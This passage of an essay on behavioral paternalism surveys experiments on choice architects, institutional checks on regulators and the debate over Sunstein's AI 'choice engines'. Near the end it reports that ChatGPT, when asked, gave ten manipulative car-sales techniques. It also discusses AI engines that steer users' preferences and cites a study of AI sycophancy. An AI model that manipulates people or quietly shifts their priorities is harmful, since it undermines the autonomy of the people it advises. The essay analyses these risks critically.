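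### Delaying every payment

Present bias is the usual argument for making people more patient. Suppose a chooser counts any money that doesn't arrive today at a fifth of its value. The three plans in the table are then worth €3, €3.80 and €4.40 to him, so he takes the least patient one. If the researchers delay every payment by a week, he discounts all of them equally, and the plans are worth €3, €2.20 and €1.20. He then takes the most patient one without any help.

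Ambuehl and colleagues added a one-week delay to one menu for each architect. With the delay, architects choosing for themselves took €0.31 less of the early money, and they expected choosers to take €0.23 less. They evidently understood that a delay makes people more patient, so an architect worried about present bias should have relaxed her restrictions. Instead the restrictions became slightly tighter, though the change could have been due to chance. The architects seem to have disapproved of impatience in itself.

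This result is awkward for behavioral paternalists, who say they want to correct mistakes and leave tastes alone. However, the architects may have thought that choosers had failed to add up the payments, a mistake that a week's delay wouldn't correct.

Architects responded to the chooser's own wishes, when they knew them, as well as to what they expected him to do. In some rounds they learned whether he considered himself patient or impatient and whether he was happy with that. The amount they let impatient choosers take early was €0.31 lower for those who regretted their decisions than for those who were content. They were also about as lenient with patient choosers who regretted their patience as with contented impatient ones, although they expected the patient choosers to take about a euro less.

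### Projecting ideals or mistakes

A choice architect who knows nothing about the chooser can still use her own ideals and weaknesses as a guide. Ambuehl and colleagues call this projective paternalism. An ideals-projective paternalist acts as if other people share her ideals, or ought to. A mistakes-projective paternalist assumes that other people share her weaknesses, and tries to keep them from choices that she makes but wishes she didn't.

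One supporter of a soda tax might drink three cans a day, wish he could stop, and assume that other drinkers feel the same. He is projecting his mistakes onto them. Another supporter, who has never liked soda and thinks nobody would lose much by giving it up, is projecting her ideals.

The two kinds of projection imply opposite correlations between how patiently architects choose for themselves and how much patience they demand from others. Let *u* be the degree of patience a person considers ideal and *m* the amount by which she falls short of it, so that her actual choice is *c* = *u* − *m*. Someone who chooses patiently probably has a high *u*, a low *m*, or both. If architects project their ideals, the patient ones will demand more patience from others. If they project their mistakes, the patient ones will demand less, because they expect others to fall only slightly short of the ideal.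 Both predictions assume that people with the most patient ideals don't also fall much further short of them. Architects who relied on accurate facts about the choosers would show no correlation.

Ambuehl and colleagues measured the architects' own patience online, three to six days before the laboratory session. They used different sums and delays so that architects couldn't repeat their earlier answers. Among architects who withheld at least one plan, the most patient let choosers take about €1.04 less as an early payment than the least patient did. The correlation therefore fits ideals-projective paternalism. Some architects may still have projected their mistakes, but too few to reverse the correlation.

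The architects who never withheld anything had similar ideas to the other architects about what was good for people, but were less willing to impose them. When the researchers later required everyone to pick a single plan for a chooser, these architects followed their own tastes about as closely as the rest.

### Restrictions that affect more people than intended

Architects also tended to think choosers would behave like them, an error psychologists call the false consensus effect. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.27 more of the money early than the most patient architects expected.

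This error affected the restrictions. A patient architect assumes that hardly anyone wants the least patient plan, so she thinks removing it will affect almost no one. Architects who restricted choices expected, on average, to change what 9.5 percent of choosers got. Patient and impatient architects gave similar estimates, but the patient ones affected more people. In the most patient quarter, 29.5 percent underestimated how many choosers their restrictions would affect, compared with 9.0 percent in the least patient quarter.

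Ambuehl and colleagues therefore call the interventions misguided even by the architects' own aims. Patient architects overruled more people than impatient ones did, although they didn't mean to overrule more. Telling architects how other people choose didn't make them project less.

The damage was small, though, because most people chose the most patient plan when they were free to. On average, the restrictions would have changed the choices of only 5.6 percent of people, a share that most architects overestimated. The same error would matter more if a government banned a product that many people wanted but its officials didn't.

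### Taxes on other people's habits

Ambuehl and colleagues also asked 403 participants, including 100 from an additional experiment, about four real policies: Swiss taxes on alcohol, tobacco and sugary drinks, and a tighter limit on short-term loans in Germany. People who had demanded more patience from others in the laboratory tended to support all four policies more strongly, although the evidence was weaker for the sugary drinks tax and the loan limit.

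Nonsmokers were also keener on the tobacco tax, people who seldom binge drank on the alcohol tax, and thinner people on the tax on sugary drinks. If heavy drinkers had projected their own mistakes onto others, they should have favored the alcohol tax. Pedersen and colleagues' survey about self-control had similar results.

Self-interest could produce the same pattern, since smokers pay tobacco taxes. It is central to Lassen and Mahler's theory of how people form attitudes toward paternalistic policies. Ambuehl and colleagues therefore asked their participants, who lived in Germany, about Swiss taxes, which they wouldn't have to pay. But the loan question was about Germany, and self-interest may explain why people with credit card debt were less willing to restrict loans.

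Smokers might also doubt that tobacco taxes work. In a separate American survey, the researchers accounted for people's beliefs about whether each policy would work. They still found signs of ideals-projective paternalism in attitudes to alcohol taxes and compulsory retirement saving, but no clear signs for soda taxes or loan limits. They found no support for mistakes-projective paternalism for any of the four policies.

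### When the chooser lacks information

The choosers in Cologne could see exactly what each plan paid, but *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann 2024) varied how much choosers knew. The choice was between a safe sum and a lottery that had a 20 percent chance of paying nothing but was worth €1 more on average. The architects, again students, knew the odds and could impose either option or let the chooser decide.

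In the first experiment, with 300 architects, choosers saw between zero and a thousand practice draws of the lottery, or learned the exact odds. The more the choosers knew, the less often architects intervened. In the second, with 600 architects, 22 percent intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, and about 8 percent did when he knew them exactly. This difference fits John Stuart Mill's view that a bystander may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

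Mill's bystander considers only what the other man wants. Grossmann's model lets an architect consider her own taste as well:

*W* = *φU* + (1 − *φ*)*V*

Here *U* is 1 if the outcome matches the architect's preference and 0 if it doesn't, *V* is defined the same way for the chooser's preference, and *φ* is the weight the architect puts on her own preference. For Mill's bystander, *φ* is zero. Grossmann estimates *φ* at about a third.

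Suppose an architect with that weight has to impose one of the options on a stranger, and she thinks a share *q* of people prefer her favorite. Her favorite then scores *φ* + *q*(1 − *φ*), and the other option scores (1 − *q*)(1 − *φ*). With *φ* at one third, the scores are equal when *q* is one quarter, so she will impose her favorite even if she believes that up to three quarters of people prefer the other. She also minds a chooser's mistake three times as much when it leads him away from her favorite as when it leads him toward it.

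Some architects knew what the chooser would have picked if he had known the odds. Among those who intervened, learning that he would have picked the safe sum made them 25 percentage points more likely to impose it. Preferring the safe sum themselves made them about 13 points more likely to impose it, but Grossmann can't rule out that the two effects were equal, or that the architects' own preference had no effect.

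Projection doesn't fully explain the architects' choices, which also leaned toward the safe sum. When the architect and the chooser both preferred the safe sum, architects who intervened imposed it in 43 of 54 cases. When both preferred the lottery, architects who intervened imposed it in only 12 of 23. In the other 11, they imposed the safe sum, which neither they nor the chooser preferred. The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Grossmann suggests that an architect who imposes a gamble may feel responsible if it pays nothing. Drug regulators may be cautious about new drugs for a similar reason.

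About 80 percent of the architects who could tell choosers the odds did so, whether or not they could also impose an option. Only 28 of the 290 who could do both imposed one. Of these 290, architects who withheld the odds were more likely to impose an option than those who shared them (24 percent against 6 percent). Grossmann estimates that about 3 percent of architects kept choosers ignorant in order to intervene. Architects were also less likely to share the odds if they thought ignorance would push choosers toward the option the architects preferred.

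### Informing and restricting in the United States

Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, matched each of more than 14,000 American adults with a recipient who could have $4 for certain or an even chance of $10 or nothing. The recipient had the odds wrong and was about to take the gamble, but the researchers told participants that he would have preferred the $4 if he had known the real odds. Some participants could give him the $4, while others could correct his information and let him choose.

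The first study had 8,004 participants. About 87 percent of those who could inform the recipient did so, but only about 32 percent of those who could impose the $4 did, even though the recipient would end up with the same payment. It made little difference whether he had miscalculated the odds himself or received false information. Republicans made similar decisions to everyone else.

A second study, with 6,033 new participants, produced similar figures, 82.5 and 35.4 percent. It also included a third group, who had to assign the recipient one of the two payments. About 70 percent gave him the $4. The other 30 percent gave him the gamble, knowing he wouldn't want it. People who liked taking risks were more likely to do this, so some of them were probably projecting their own tastes. But the gamble was worth $5 on average, so others may have thought it was the better deal.

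Bartling and colleagues use these figures to estimate how many Americans hold each view of paternalism. About 35 percent would impose what the recipient wants. If 70 percent think he should have the $4, roughly another third agree with him about the payment but would leave him free to choose the wrong option by mistake. The researchers call this group libertarian paternalists. They classify the 17.5 percent who didn't correct his information as putting their own view of his welfare above his preference. Some of these may have answered carelessly, although the survey screened for attention.

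Later studies had similar findings. Bartling and Srinivasan (2025), in *Paternalistic interventions*, found in another large American sample that people were more willing to inform others than to restrict their choices, and also more willing to receive information than restrictions. Participants intervened more when they thought the other person was prone to error, and they were more willing to accept help if they could refuse it. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, in *Paternalism Across the World*, surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries and found that people generally prefer soft paternalism to hard, though the preference varies widely from place to place.

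These results reflect better on paternalists than the Cologne results, where architects often removed a plan when they could have advised against it. One likely reason for the difference is that information helps a chooser who has the odds wrong, but not one who knows the figures and wants his money today. If so, people are most likely to restrict others when they disagree with them about what is worth having, which is also when their own tastes are the least reliable guide.

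### From students to officials

Ambuehl and colleagues, like Grossmann, studied students who were deciding about small sums without training, staff or anyone to answer to. An experienced official might be more careful, or might feel more entitled to overrule people. Larger stakes could also make choice architects think harder or become more protective.

There is a little evidence about advisers. Ambuehl and colleagues cite two studies in which professional financial advisers steered clients toward the investments they chose for themselves, though they may have done so because they thought the investments were good. Grossmann describes an experiment by Buckle and Luhan in which advisers who could override an investor's decisions in an investment game used both the investor's preferences and their own.

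The Cologne experiment was mainly about removing options, but projection could also influence nudges. Whoever sets a default has to decide what is good for people, and the architects' advice followed the same pattern as their restrictions. Even architects who never withheld a plan mostly advised against the impatient ones.

None of these experiments changed the choice architects' own tastes to see whether their restrictions changed too, so something else, such as upbringing, may explain both the tastes and the restrictions. The cause matters little to people subject to the restrictions. If an agency's officials are all thrifty, its pension default will probably be strict whether or not their thrift is the cause.

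## Institutional rules meant to constrain behavioral paternalists

Advocates and critics of paternalism have both proposed rules to constrain officials. For example, an agency that favors saving might do less harm with a strict pension default if it had to publish its reasons, test the default first and renew it every few years. Most of these rules address only one weakness, so a rule that makes officials think harder may do nothing about lobbying.

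### Rules against bias

The easiest remedy is to tell officials about their biases. The Behavioural Insights Team doubts that this is enough, and warns in its 2018 report *Behavioural Government* that urging people to be less biased can backfire. The team would rather change how departments work.

Some of its proposals make it easier to abandon a bad plan. Policy teams would schedule "break points", an idea borrowed from surgery, to reconsider a plan before continuing. In a pre-mortem, they would imagine that the policy had failed and work out why. Someone might then point out that a soda tax could lead shoppers to buy fruit juice instead, an objection that is awkward to raise in a meeting called to approve the tax. Officials reading a study that favors the tax would ask whether they would have trusted the same study if it had found the opposite.

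Getting outsiders to challenge a policy effectively is harder. Armies use "red teams" to look for weaknesses in a plan, but the Behavioural Insights Team says that people tend to dismiss criticism from outsiders. It therefore suggests that part of the policy team split off to act as critics. Officials are more likely to listen to colleagues, but colleagues are also more likely to share their assumptions. Outside experts can still help if they see the evidence while officials are collecting it, because officials defend a document once it is finished.

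Glaeser would slow governments down. He wants paternalists to stay close to existing policies, which voters can judge from experience, and to try new ones on a small scale. He also values the US Senate and Supreme Court for the cooling-off periods they create. A delay might have helped at Love Canal, where a governor in a close race agreed to move hundreds of families. But delay does harm when the danger is real, and caution preserves bad rules as well as good ones. Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians already tend to favor whichever plan is current policy.

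Retrospective review makes officials check whether a rule did what they expected. American regulators rarely do this, according to a 2018 commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, so they miss the kind of feedback a shopper gets from a bad purchase. British law requires reviews of many regulations, usually within five years. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, counted 40 overdue reviews in November 2026, down from 47 in May. The department that made a rule usually writes the review too, which is a weakness even when the review is on time.

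### Rules against bad incentives

Thaler and Sunstein's main safeguard is the publicity principle, which they adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. It forbids a government from adopting a policy it could not or would not defend in public. Subliminal messages urging people to save would fail the test, while a pension default that the government announces and explains would pass.

The publicity principle restrains officials whose real methods would embarrass them, but it does little to restrain those with a respectable excuse. A legislator allied with milk producers, for example, can defend a high soda tax on health grounds. Nobody enforces the principle either, so officials decide for themselves what they would be willing to defend.

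The evidence suggests that publicity mostly doesn't spoil nudges, which removes one reason officials might have to resist it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form, which came with a default, about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. Some people learned about the default beforehand, and others learned afterward and could revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found much the same in a 2018 laboratory experiment with real money, in which a default encouraged people to contribute to climate protection. Telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both didn't significantly weaken its effect.

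These results remove an excuse for keeping defaults secret, but they also show that disclosure does little to protect the chooser. If people follow a good default after being warned about it, they will probably follow a bad one too. Disclosure therefore has to work mainly through journalists, rival politicians and researchers, who can object to a default on behalf of people who never think about it.

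A separate office can also check an agency's analysis. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the White House reviews agencies' significant rules and can send them back. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, which Gibson chairs, rates departments' assessments of their own proposals but can't stop a rule. Civil Service World's *Regulation ‘too often the default response’ to policy problems, report warns*, which covers research by the think tank Re:State, reports that the committee has rated a quarter of the assessments weak or very weak since 2022, with "no repercussions". Departments are supposed to compare their options early, but Re:State's interviewees said officials often write the comparison afterward to justify a decision to regulate.

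Legislators can still use the committee's opinions. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *evidence parliament can trust* (2026) gives the example of Sir Christopher Chope, a member of parliament who cited the committee's severe criticism of a bill on renting. The committee had objected that the government introduced the bill without a proper assessment.

Soft paternalism may escape this kind of review. According to the OECD's *United Kingdom*, British departments must complete a full assessment for measures in primary legislation and for regulations that change businesses' direct costs by more than £10 million a year. A poster campaign that shames drinkers needs no legislation and imposes no direct cost on business, so campaigns of this kind, which Glaeser considers the hardest to monitor, are among the least likely to be formally reviewed.

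An expiry date makes supporters of a rule defend it again after some years, instead of leaving its opponents to find the votes for repeal. In the earlier example, an official choosing for 1,000 people did better than they would have done themselves if a bad rule lasted one year, but worse if it lasted three. Making rules expire after a year therefore helps only to the extent that legislators recognize the bad ones and let them expire. If they recognized half of them and renewed the rest for two more years, the official would do no better than the people she was correcting. Every renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to change the rule and politicians another chance to ask them for money.

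Constitutional limits are harder for a government to remove. The economist Jan Schnellenbach has examined soft paternalism using constitutional economics, a field Buchanan helped found, which asks what powers people would give a government before they know who will run it or whose habits it will dislike. A smoker who expected nonsmokers to win every election would presumably grant less power than one who expected smokers to win. People who couldn't predict the winner might allow defaults that are easy to opt out of and forbid campaigns that shame a minority. But such limits are vague. A court can easily enforce a ban on fines for drinking soda, but it would struggle to decide how long a form can be before opting out is no longer easy.

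### Rules against missing knowledge

Easy opt-outs and active choice let officials rely on what people know about themselves. A one-click opt-out releases the people who use it, and if an agency has to publish how many people opt out and who they are, outsiders can also see whether the default suits low-paid workers as well as managers. A low opt-out rate is weak evidence that the default suits people, since they often stay with defaults they would never have picked. Active choice gives better information but requires everyone to decide.

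The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff propose replacing some nudges with boosts, which build a person's skill at deciding instead of steering the decision. One of the best-known boosts teaches people to turn percentages into counts. Suppose 1 percent of women in a screening program have cancer, and the test detects 90 percent of cancers but gives a false positive for 9 percent of healthy women. Many people, including doctors, conclude that a woman with a positive result probably has cancer. Counting makes the answer easier to see. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so only 9 of the roughly 98 positive results are correct.

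Someone teaching this method doesn't need to know how much a patient fears surgery, because the patient uses the method to make her own decision. In *Boosts*, Grüne-Yanoff (2021) accuses Rizzo and Whitman of fatalism for concluding that paternalists practically never know enough to intervene. He replies that, because of this advantage, boosts can succeed without most of the knowledge Rizzo and Whitman list.

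The evidence is mixed on whether boosts such as financial education work. Daniel Fernandes and colleagues concluded in a 2014 review that financial education explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in people's financial behavior. Tim Kaiser and colleagues reviewed 76 randomized trials in 2022 and found that such courses improve both knowledge and behavior. Boosts also take effort, so they may mainly reach people who were already careful. Someone also has to choose the syllabus, and a course that a credit card company pays for may explain how to manage debt but say little about avoiding it.

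### What trials reveal about nudges

Randomized trials let officials measure a policy's effect instead of guessing it. For example, a city that wants drivers to pay old traffic fines can send its usual letter to a random half of them and a simpler letter to the rest, then compare how many in each group pay.

Such trials revealed the gap mentioned earlier between nudges' average effect in government (1.4 percentage points) and in academic journals (8.7). *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) takes the government figure from the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team, which shared the results of all their trials, including the failures.

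DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. For example, journal studies more often involved in-person contact, while the units mostly sent letters and emails.

The sample sizes in DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper show how selective publication can greatly exaggerate an effect. The median nudge in the journals went to 484 people, and a study of that size can reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 percentage points. Its estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. Suppose a nudge really raises enrollment by 1.4 points, and researchers write up only significant results. Any favorable estimate they publish from a study of this size will then be at least three times the true effect. The median nudge in the nudge units'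 trials went to 10,006 people, so an estimate of about 0.6 points was enough to be significant.

An official who relied on journals would therefore expect nudges to have far larger effects than they do, even if she read the journals without bias. DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to guess the units' average effect. The median guess was 4 points overall but 1.95 among people who worked on nudges for a living. The specialists did well in this test, which is one of the few direct tests of their judgment.

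The trials leave out two things that critics of paternalism care about. They hardly ever involved defaults, which tend to have larger effects than letters and are harder for an inattentive person to escape. They also measured what people did but not whether they were glad they did it. If a letter persuades 2 percent more workers to join a savings plan, the trial doesn't show whether those workers should have paid off their debts first. A city could learn more by asking a random sample of those workers six months later whether they would join again.

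### Whether cities follow their own evidence

A trial restrains officials only if they act on the result. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) asked departments in 30 American cities, which had run 73 trials with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019, whether they had gone on to use any of the nudges they tested. The departments had done so after 27 percent of the trials.

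The results of the trials made surprisingly little difference to whether departments adopted a nudge. They did so after 10 of the 33 trials that found a clear benefit and after 4 of the 16 that found no benefit or a negative effect. With so few trials, good evidence may matter more than these figures suggest. Adoption rose from 17 percent in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 percent in the third with the largest, though that difference could also be due to chance.

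Adoption was more likely when the city already sent the letter. Departments adopted the nudge in 14 of the 21 trials that changed an existing letter or email, but in only 6 of the 52 that created a new one. Experts had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organizational inertia. Someone already has the job of sending an existing letter, and changing its wording takes little work. A new letter usually has no budget or staff once the trial ends, so the department stops sending it.

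City staff evidently procrastinate, as do workers who never return a pension form. If the cities had adopted every nudge that worked, the outcomes they cared about would have improved by an average of 2.70 points, but the actual gain was only about 0.89 points. When the researchers asked what would help, city employees ranked attention from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

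For anyone who wants trials to restrain policymakers, the 4 adoptions after unsuccessful trials are more worrying than the good letters that were never sent. A legislature could require a department to state in advance what trial result would make it drop a policy, which would also make a disappointing result harder to explain away.

### Nudge units and review offices in 2026

Some of the bodies that carry out these checks have lost staff, independence or official support. The Behavioural Insights Team began in 2010 as seven people in Britain's Cabinet Office and left the government in 2014. Nesta, a charity, says the team grew into a consulting organization with over 250 staff and has run more than 700 trials. Nesta now owns all of it, according to the team's *About us* page on the government's website. The team no longer answers to ministers, but it depends on clients, who may not want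 to hear that their policy failed.

In the United States, the White House's behavioral science team disbanded in 2017, but the Office of Evaluation Sciences survives in another agency and was recruiting in June (*Apply for an OES Evaluation Fellowship!*, 2026). Its recent subjects include callers who hang up on a suicide hotline and the government's use of AI chat tools, so a good deal of its work has little to do with steering people for their own good.

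Other American evaluators have fared worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Next for Federal Evidence-Based Policymaking* describes canceled evaluation contracts and layoffs of staff who worked on evidence. In February 2026 the Data Foundation (2026) and another nonprofit protested that the government was effectively dismantling the office that evaluates federal programs for children and families.

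In February 2025 President Trump extended White House review to independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, by ordering them to send their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA may catch an agency's mistakes about consumers, but because it answers to the president, it is a weak check on a president who wants a rule for political reasons.

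British ministers have considered abolishing their reviewer, the Regulatory Policy Committee. In a 2026 letter to the prime minister, the Royal Statistical Society asked the government not to close the committee before publishing its plans for public discussion. The letter put the expected saving at only about £500,000 a year. The committee was still publishing in late November. In September, the government told ministers to stop holding unnecessary public consultations, according to the Cabinet Office's *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* (2026). Consultations are another way for outsiders to spot mistakes.

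In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) argue that departments regulate too much because businesses and consumers bear the cost, which never appears in a department's budget. As a check, they proposed a Better Regulation Executive at the center of government, with an outside chair. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) reports that the government restored a body of that name in November, under William Sargent. Its target is to cut the administrative burden on businesses by 25 percent, which the Treasury values at £5.6 billion a year.

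That target may get rid of pointless forms, but it is a poor test of paternalism, because a soda tax at three times the right rate requires no more paperwork than one at the right rate.

### Who corrects the overseers

Reviewers have biases and career incentives too. If officials' biases make a reviewer necessary, the reviewer's biases seem to require another reviewer, and so on without end. The value of adding a reviewer depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the officials.

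Suppose officials propose 100 rules, of which 20 would do harm, and a reviewer with a veto misjudges one rule in five. If his errors are independent of theirs, he blocks 16 of the harmful rules and approves 4. If he shares all their misconceptions, he approves all 20. If he shares their misconceptions about half of the harmful rules, he approves those 10 and 2 of the other 10, for a total of 12. In general, if officials and reviewer each err with probability *e*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of all proposals that are both harmful and approved is *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*).

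Even an independent reviewer does some harm, because he also blocks 16 of the 80 good rules. He is useful only if a harmful rule does more harm than a good rule does good. A second independent reviewer would reduce the harmful rules from 4 to about 1, but would also reduce the good ones from 64 to about 51. Adding him would be worthwhile only if a harmful rule did more than four times as much harm as a good rule did good. The sensible number of reviewers is therefore probably one or two.

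Independence is hard to achieve. Sunstein ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, while the agencies were developing the fuel economy standard that Viscusi and Gayer criticized, and he has since defended the argument that the standard could help inattentive buyers. He may be right, but a reviewer who accepts an agency's theory about consumers is unlikely to find a mistake in it. Evidence from the British aid economists suggests that reviewers can also pick up a bias from the document they read, since talking in pairs did not reduce the economists' framing effect. A reviewer who receives the raw figures and writes his own summary has a better chance of noticing what the agency's wording concealed.

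A randomized trial is in some ways the most independent check on officials, because its errors come largely from chance rather than from anyone's beliefs about shoppers. But officials decide what the trial measures. If they measure only soda purchases, a 60-cent tax will look more successful than a 20-cent one, even when 20 cents is the right rate.

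## The dispute over AI systems that correct consumers' mistakes

Even a well-tested soda tax applies the same rate to everyone, including people who need no correction. Sunstein thinks AI could instead help people individually. A choice engine, as he calls it, uses information about a particular consumer to recommend options that suit them. He introduced the idea in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), developed it in *Brave new world?* (2025), and defended it as compatible with liberalism in *Liberal AI* (2026).

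### Why the same help for everyone can backfire

Sunstein begins his argument with evidence against some of the gentlest policies. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it, who may mostly just feel ashamed. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same fault, and people in a large sample would have paid an average of about $1 not to see them. Reports on household energy use save people money on average, but some people would pay not to get them. Sunstein concludes that a policy can improve the average choice and still leave people worse off overall.

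Personal advice could do much better than a uniform policy in the earlier model of a population with opposite biases. The average loss in that model was 0.33 without any correction, and the best uniform correction barely reduced it. An AI system that corrected each person exactly would reduce the loss to zero. If it corrected two thirds of people exactly and missed the rest by one step, for example by correcting someone with no bias, the loss would be about 0.17. But if it mistook one person in six for the opposite type, the loss would return to 0.33 even if it corrected everyone else exactly.

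### Advice on one car

Suppose a woman is choosing between a gasoline car for $30,000 and a hybrid for $32,000. She will keep the car for ten years, and the hybrid would save her $600 a year in fuel, or $6,000 in total. Because of present bias she counts only 30 percent of that, or $1,800, so the hybrid doesn't seem worth the extra $2,000.

A choice engine would ask how she uses a car and what she likes, or infer some of this from data about her. It would then put the $6,000 next to the $2,000 and rank a few cars as Good, Better and Best. It might instead show one car, labeled "Best For You", and reveal the others if she asked. In either version, she can ignore the advice and buy the cheaper car. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* (2024) describes another of Sunstein's examples, in which a buyer with no interest in electric cars gets a recommendation for an efficient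 gasoline model.

The engine could also count the damage from carbon emissions, at $100 a ton in Sunstein's illustration. That part of the advice would be for other people's benefit, so it wouldn't be paternalism. Sunstein suggests that buyers could see the ranking with and without the carbon damage.

Sunstein tried out the idea on ChatGPT in 2024. It listed seven mid-size cars with good fuel economy, which he thought "pretty good". When he said that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, it listed eight breeds, and he reported that the answer almost perfectly matched his tastes. But eight popular breeds would suit almost anyone who likes large dogs, so the match is evidence that the system had information about dogs, but not that it had much information about him.

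### From a list to a ban

Choice engines can be more or less forceful. Sunstein's examples, which come from both cars and pensions, run roughly in this order:

| Type of engine | What the consumer gets | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Options that fit the needs they described | There is no recommendation to refuse |
| Recommendation or default | A "best" car, or a pension plan chosen for them | Pick another one |
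| Barriers | Warnings, "are you sure?" questions and extra clicks | Get through them |
| Ban | Only the option the engine judges best | Impossible |

Sunstein doesn't consider a plain menu paternalistic. He calls an engine with barriers moderately paternalistic and one that forbids other options highly paternalistic. He describes this last type, which is hard paternalism, but doesn't recommend it.

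He calls helpful barriers "light patterns", in contrast to the dark patterns companies use. They use much the same techniques that more than doubled acceptance of the fictitious data protection plan. Warnings and extra clicks that could keep a worker out of a fund with high fees could also keep her out of a fund she has good reason to want.

Sunstein also doesn't expect engines to replace regulation. He calls mandates such as fuel economy standards crude and thinks engines might be a better alternative, or might help people choose among the cars a mandate allows. He writes of engines "authorized or required by law", so the government might require that people have access to one, even if they remain free to reject its advice.

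### What Sunstein concedes

Sunstein thinks AI can avoid treating everyone alike and "need not suffer from present bias", though he adds in a footnote that it might. He also concedes, citing Rizzo and Whitman, that an engine relying on a few facts, such as age and income, could repeat the faults of uniform policies. AI may have human biases or new ones that nobody has named. For example, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that the six leading models it tested were susceptible to nudges when they made choices on a screen.

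Sunstein's third concession is that an engine's designers may want people's money. To illustrate the danger, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. Along with some remarks about ethics, it gave ten techniques, including showing buyers even more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. In *Liberal AI*, he says illiberal AI is already "in place".

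He wants the law to prevent deception and manipulation, and perhaps to restrict hidden fees and dominated options. An option is dominated if it is worse than another in some way and better in none, such as a pension fund that charges higher fees than another with the same investments. Officials can ban such a fund without knowing anyone's tastes, so this proposal largely avoids the knowledge problem. But neither car in the example dominates the other, because one costs less to buy and the other costs less to run.

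### The objection to good advice

The dangers on Sunstein's list all come from bad choice engines. In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord objects even to good ones, because he thinks the greatest danger is that they work. The institute trains and funds people who build AI.

Sunstein reads both Hayek and the philosopher John Stuart Mill as defending freedom of choice mainly because people know their own circumstances best. On that reading, the case for leaving people alone weakens if AI comes to have better information than they do. McCord replies that Mill also valued choosing because judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use. The woman who accepts the hybrid gets a better car but no practice in weighing price against comfort. If she also accepts AI's recommendations on her investments, medical treatment and career for ten years, she can still opt out, but she may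 no longer have the judgment to know when she should. McCord would say that she has gained agency, the ability to get what she wants, but lost autonomy, which he defines as deciding for herself what to want.

McCord is a little unfair to Sunstein, who bases *Liberal AI* on autonomy and dignity as well as knowledge. In his 2021 essay on Hayek, Sunstein also rejected Hayek's remark that there would be "little case for liberty" if some people were omniscient. But Sunstein would protect autonomy mainly by keeping every option open, and McCord denies that this is enough.

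McCord's evidence comes mostly from education and office work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that high school students with access to ChatGPT did 48 percent better on practice problems and 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. In the same experiment, a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Students are also supposed to be learning mathematics, while car buyers are rarely trying to improve their judgment. Someone who buys a car every eight years gets little practice with or without AI advice, and people have long relied on doctors and brokers without losing the ability to think. McCord's objection is more convincing if one system advises a person on nearly everything, since people who rely on a broker still make other decisions themselves, such as which doctor to see.

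McCord's other main argument is about who decides what counts as a mistake. Sunstein's engine steers people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, so somebody has to decide whether a taste for fast cars, for example, is a bias. If the engine decides, the user may gradually adopt its priorities and believe she is becoming more rational. McCord calls this "constitutional drift". *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to an AI made people's choices converge on average. McCord could call that drift, but Sunstein could reply that the choices converged because people had started with different mistakes and gave them up.

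Even treating present bias as a mistake depends on a disputable judgment. Sunstein imagines a man called John who regards next year's John as a different person and cares less about him. If John is right, neglecting next year's fuel bill isn't a mistake about his own welfare. Sunstein assumes that John is one person over time, as most people would. An AI system that corrects present bias is built on the same assumption about every user.

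*Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. Recommending a hybrid to someone who wants to save money concerns only means, but steering her away from a fast car because speed is foolish to want overrides an end. The philosopher Michael Kühler has argued that health apps can do neither, because they can't tell whether a user values health for itself or as a means to something else. Hofmann replies that AI systems already predict people's preferences in many fields, so they could do both.

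Hofmann also worries that algorithmic paternalism has no "pater" (father) whom people could question or hold accountable. That seems overstated for a commercial engine, since a legislature can make the company that sells it liable. But perhaps nobody at the company decided to show this woman the hybrid first, in which case nobody can tell her why it came first. Hofmann doesn't conclude that people should avoid AI, and he thinks the merits of each kind of paternalism depend on the context.

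### Whether the taste exists before the choice

An AI system can find out what someone wants only if that person's preferences already exist. In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, a short note from 1982, Buchanan denied that people come to the market with a complete ranking of their options. He thought they form preferences in the process of choosing, so they don't know beforehand what they will choose. He argued that even an omniscient designer couldn't know this unless people lack free will. If he is right, no record of past choices, however long, contains the information the system would need.

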